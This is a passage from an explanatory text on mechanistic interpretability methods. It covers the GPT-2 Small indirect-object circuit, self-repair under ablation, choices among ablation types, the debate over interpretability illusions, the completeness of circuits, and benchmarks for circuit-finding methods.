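Both problems occur in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object and the only name that occurs once. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the test sentences, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all of them.

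The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another chosen component and leaves its other connections alone. They arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" from the position before |
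| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction | The second "John" | Give the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | The last token | Pass the signal on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | The last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
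| Backup name mover | The last token | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

With all other heads set to average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account without relying on ablation.

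The researchers found the backup heads by accident, when they removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal as backup name movers. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the removal, so observing the intact model would not have been enough to identify them all.

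The MLP layers behaved like A and B in the example with the lower threshold. The model still performed well when any one of them was removed, except for the first, which matters for nearly everything. Removing all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not investigate these layers further, so the published circuit contains only attention heads.

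### How models make up for missing parts

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for this behaviour.

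Researchers removed a model's layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much removing the layer changes that logit when later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the removal also deprives later layers of input.

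After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which tend to lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. Together, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss at middle layers, where they were strongest.

The two responses have different implications for location, but ablation alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. This is the head's true net contribution, and a method that measures only the head's direct output would overstate it. Now suppose nothing subtracts from the head's contribution, but another head adds 0.7 when the first is removed. The logit again falls by 0.3, although the first head contributed the full 1 in the normal run.

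Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly, even for the same head. It could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so that replacing a helpful head's output improved the prediction.

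Some of this repair does not involve any other component changing its behaviour. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then

change in the logit = (r − 1) · original logit + r · change in direct effect

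For example, if the original logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and r = 1.02, the change is 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in size hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, but they treat the figure as rough because the values are too erratic to average reliably.

A few neurons account for much of the remaining repair. For one head in Llama-7B, on the tokens where it mattered most, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. Many of these neurons normally counteract the head's effect on the answer, and do so less when the head is removed. Which neurons compensate also varies from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

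Attention heads can also reduce their negative effect in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small account for 39% of the self-repair that occurs when the name movers are removed. Other heads have no large negative effect in the normal run and contribute only after the removal.

It is unclear why a model would have such backups, since nobody removes its heads in normal use. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one in the model does it and signals that it is done. In support of this, the backup heads started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads with very basic jobs, such as the previous token heads, do not seem to have backups. Hochman and colleagues found alternative recall paths for about four fifths of facts,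 and these may be a similar kind of backup.

Partial self-repair does only limited harm to the search for circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they will usually stand out even if ablation understates their effect. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline components, and components in narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete, as it was for the name movers.

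### Layers that undo each other's work

Later layers also partly cancel earlier contributions without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, this means the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's contribution. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

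A cosine of −0.2 is unlikely to be chance, because two random vectors with 4,096 entries would almost never reach even −0.1. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared later, so the model learns it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. They suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

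If so, a concept a researcher can read from one layer's output may be something the model is about to correct. Removing the layer would also remove the correction, as in the example of the head and the MLP layer. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so it may be a poor guide to how long a layer's contribution lasts in newer models.

### Choices that change the answer

Researchers also get different results because "removing" a component can mean several things. Suppose a head outputs 6 after a plural subject and 4 after a singular one, and later components rely on a value of around 5. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which removes the information about whether the subject is plural but also shifts the output far from 5, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to grammar. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which removes only that information. Resample ablation inserts the head's output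 from another text, either 4 or 6, which is right about half the time and misleading otherwise.

Zero ablation gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, so they used averages instead. All their test sentences contain a repeated name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. They instead averaged over sentences with the same structure and three different names. Resampling needs many replacements because the result depends on which one is used. McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each prompt and still found considerable variation between them.

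The type of ablation also affects how much the final rescaling hides the ablation's effect. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, zero ablation shrank the final residual stream every time, mean ablation did so 98.75% of the time, and resampling did so 90.66%. For another head, which Rushing and Nanda chose because it shows the problem clearly, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling fixed.

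In activation patching, the second prompt can make the same heads look important or almost irrelevant. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with their output on sentences that gave a different signal about the position of the repeated name. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. When the other sentences repeated a different name in the same position, the damage was less than 8% as much. These heads evidently pass on where the repeated name is rather than what it is, so a researcher who varied only the name would have missed them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also warns that searches for circuits can be sensitive to the choice of contrasting prompts and to the objective.

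A test's result also depends on how it is scored. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda report that intervening on the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference in favour of "Mary" by 46.7% but changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Both figures can be true because the average difference was 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John". A 46.7% reduction leaves a difference of 1.87, which still makes "Mary" about 6.5 times as probable. Researchers disagree about which figure is better evidence about the location, and this disagreement became part of a larger dispute.

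### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues think that the direction they found is misleading, because patching it uses a route that the model does not normally use. They explain the idea with a network of three hidden units that returns its input x unchanged:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 also contains x but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0.

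We now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and not at all in unit 2. The patch treats the two units as one direction, so it spreads this difference over both and adds 2 to each. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch should produce this output if the direction carried the signal, yet unit 3 still holds its old value of 1.

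To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and patch along the rest. For the direction in the MLP layer, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For another learned direction, in the residual stream after the same layer, it fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They consider that one a faithful representation of where the names are. (Values above 100% mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.)

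*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to the toy network's unit 3, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of unit 3's direction that cannot affect the output is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the effect falls by 80% and the test would reject the right answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the supposed illusions are simply facts about distributed representations, since activity normally varies in some directions that cannot affect later components.

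Their calculation is correct, so a large drop in this test does not prove that a direction is misleading. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the roles in the toy network are interchangeable, since rotating the axes of its hidden layer can put the suspicious direction in the place of unit 3. They argue that real models are different because a similar rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components. They also had independent reasons for suspicion in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had not found a significant contribution from this MLP layer, and patching the whole layer moved the logit difference 8% the wrong way.

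Wu and colleagues also regard the 4.2% success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, and contrast it with rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that a circuit often has several contributors, and that three components with effects this large would together reliably change the answer. The low rate is therefore only weak evidence that the direction has no effect. Even if the effect is large, that is not evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

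Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general explanation. They prove that if we split a component's activity into parts at right angles to one another, then approximately

effect of the whole = effect of one part + effect of the rest

If the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If this held exactly for the MLP layer, the rest of its activity would have an effect of −8% − 46.7% = −54.7%. The patch changes the part that favours the new answer and leaves out the part that would have cancelled it, so a larger effect than that of the whole does not mean that the researcher has isolated the concept more cleanly.

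Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers find the directions. Distributed alignment search, the best-known method, trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer, and the usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. They tested these directions at the last point before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. On movie reviews in a small Qwen model, patching along the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the prompt did. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the prompt, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

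Deeper in the networks, the usual objective also produced directions that had an effect where copying the whole state had no significant effect. These directions worked mostly by changing what later heads attend to. A researcher who mapped a concept this way could mark places that the model does not use for it. Copying the whole state is a useful check because it involves no training, but it can have little effect at one position if the output also depends on another, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured combinations of positions. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful is inflated, since its effect of 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% from patching the entire stream.

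### More than one circuit can fit

Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits and answers correctly if either one works. Two research groups could each find a different circuit, and both circuits would reproduce the model's behaviour despite having no components in common. Wang and colleagues use this example to argue that a circuit should also be complete, meaning that if we remove the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still perform alike.

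incompleteness(K) = | performance of the circuit without K − performance of the model without K |

Choosing the whole first circuit as K exposes the problem, because removing it leaves nothing of the circuit while the model still works. Arora and colleagues' completeness measure tests only this choice of K. Wang and colleagues want the difference to be small for every possible K, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

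They therefore tested a sample. The circuit seemed complete when they removed random sets of heads or one class at a time. But when they built K one head at a time to maximize the difference, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and most had no clear interpretation. So even this detailed circuit leaves out something the model can use.

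A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. A researcher who compared only how well the two reproduce the behaviour would have preferred the simpler circuit, but testing random sets of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

When a network has two identical circuits, an answer that names either one is true but incomplete. A harder problem arises when two descriptions of the same network conflict. Wu and colleagues point out that a network that computes x − x + x returns x, and that we can describe it as copying the input in two different ways. Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that many incompatible circuits and explanations can fit the behaviour of one small network. If all the candidates pass the same kind of test, researchers need another reason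 to prefer one, such as simplicity or success on unfamiliar inputs. The choice of units can add more candidates, since the features of sparse autoencoders vary with the random seed.

Adolfi and colleagues showed that many versions of the search itself are also computationally intractable in the worst case. Under standard assumptions in computer science, this means that no method can guarantee an answer in a feasible time for every possible network as networks get larger.

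Finding a circuit in a trained language model may still be feasible. The worst case may be a network designed so that every shortcut fails, and training may rarely produce anything like it. If a few components matter far more than the rest, as Rushing and Nanda observed, a search can discard most of the model early. But a shortcut that works well on average does not guarantee that the circuit it finds is the smallest or the only one. Wang and colleagues' greedy search for K was such a shortcut, and it found failures that random sampling had missed.

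### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Until recently, researchers mostly tested each method on their own choice of models and prompts, so it was hard to tell whether different results came from the methods or the tasks. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods directly. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of a repeated name.

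Attribution methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits in the *MIB* benchmark. Attribution methods estimate each component's effect from gradients instead of patching the components one by one. Arora and colleagues used this approach to choose neurons for agreement. The benchmark scores a method by how well its circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour, so a method does well if it ranks the most important components first. *MIB* presents the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress.

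A high score still does not mean a circuit is complete. In the model with two identical circuits, a method that found only one of them could get a perfect score.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the same benchmark, combining the results of several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions helped to find circuits. This suggests that the ranking from any one method contains a fair amount of noise, and that a component found in only one analysis deserves some suspicion.

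For variables, methods that can learn non-linear patterns did substantially better. This result is harder to interpret because a more flexible method can learn more of the task itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an earlier warning that even a linear method sometimes scores higher than the model does, and may have learned the task instead of finding where the model performs it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks. Distributed alignment search ranks first on it, typically scoring two to three times as high as copying the whole state. They conclude that this lead is an excess of the kind they describe and does not show that the method finds a better region. The method with the highest score on such a benchmark may be the one that changes the output most.

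Researchers can avoid this problem by testing methods on models whose circuits they already know. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to contain specified circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on it to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do and how they work together. It notes that earlier circuit benchmarks tested only whether a method finds the right components. Path patching in Wang and colleagues' study likewise only identified heads that mattered. The researchers had to examine what those heads attend to and what they write to learn that some of them copy names.
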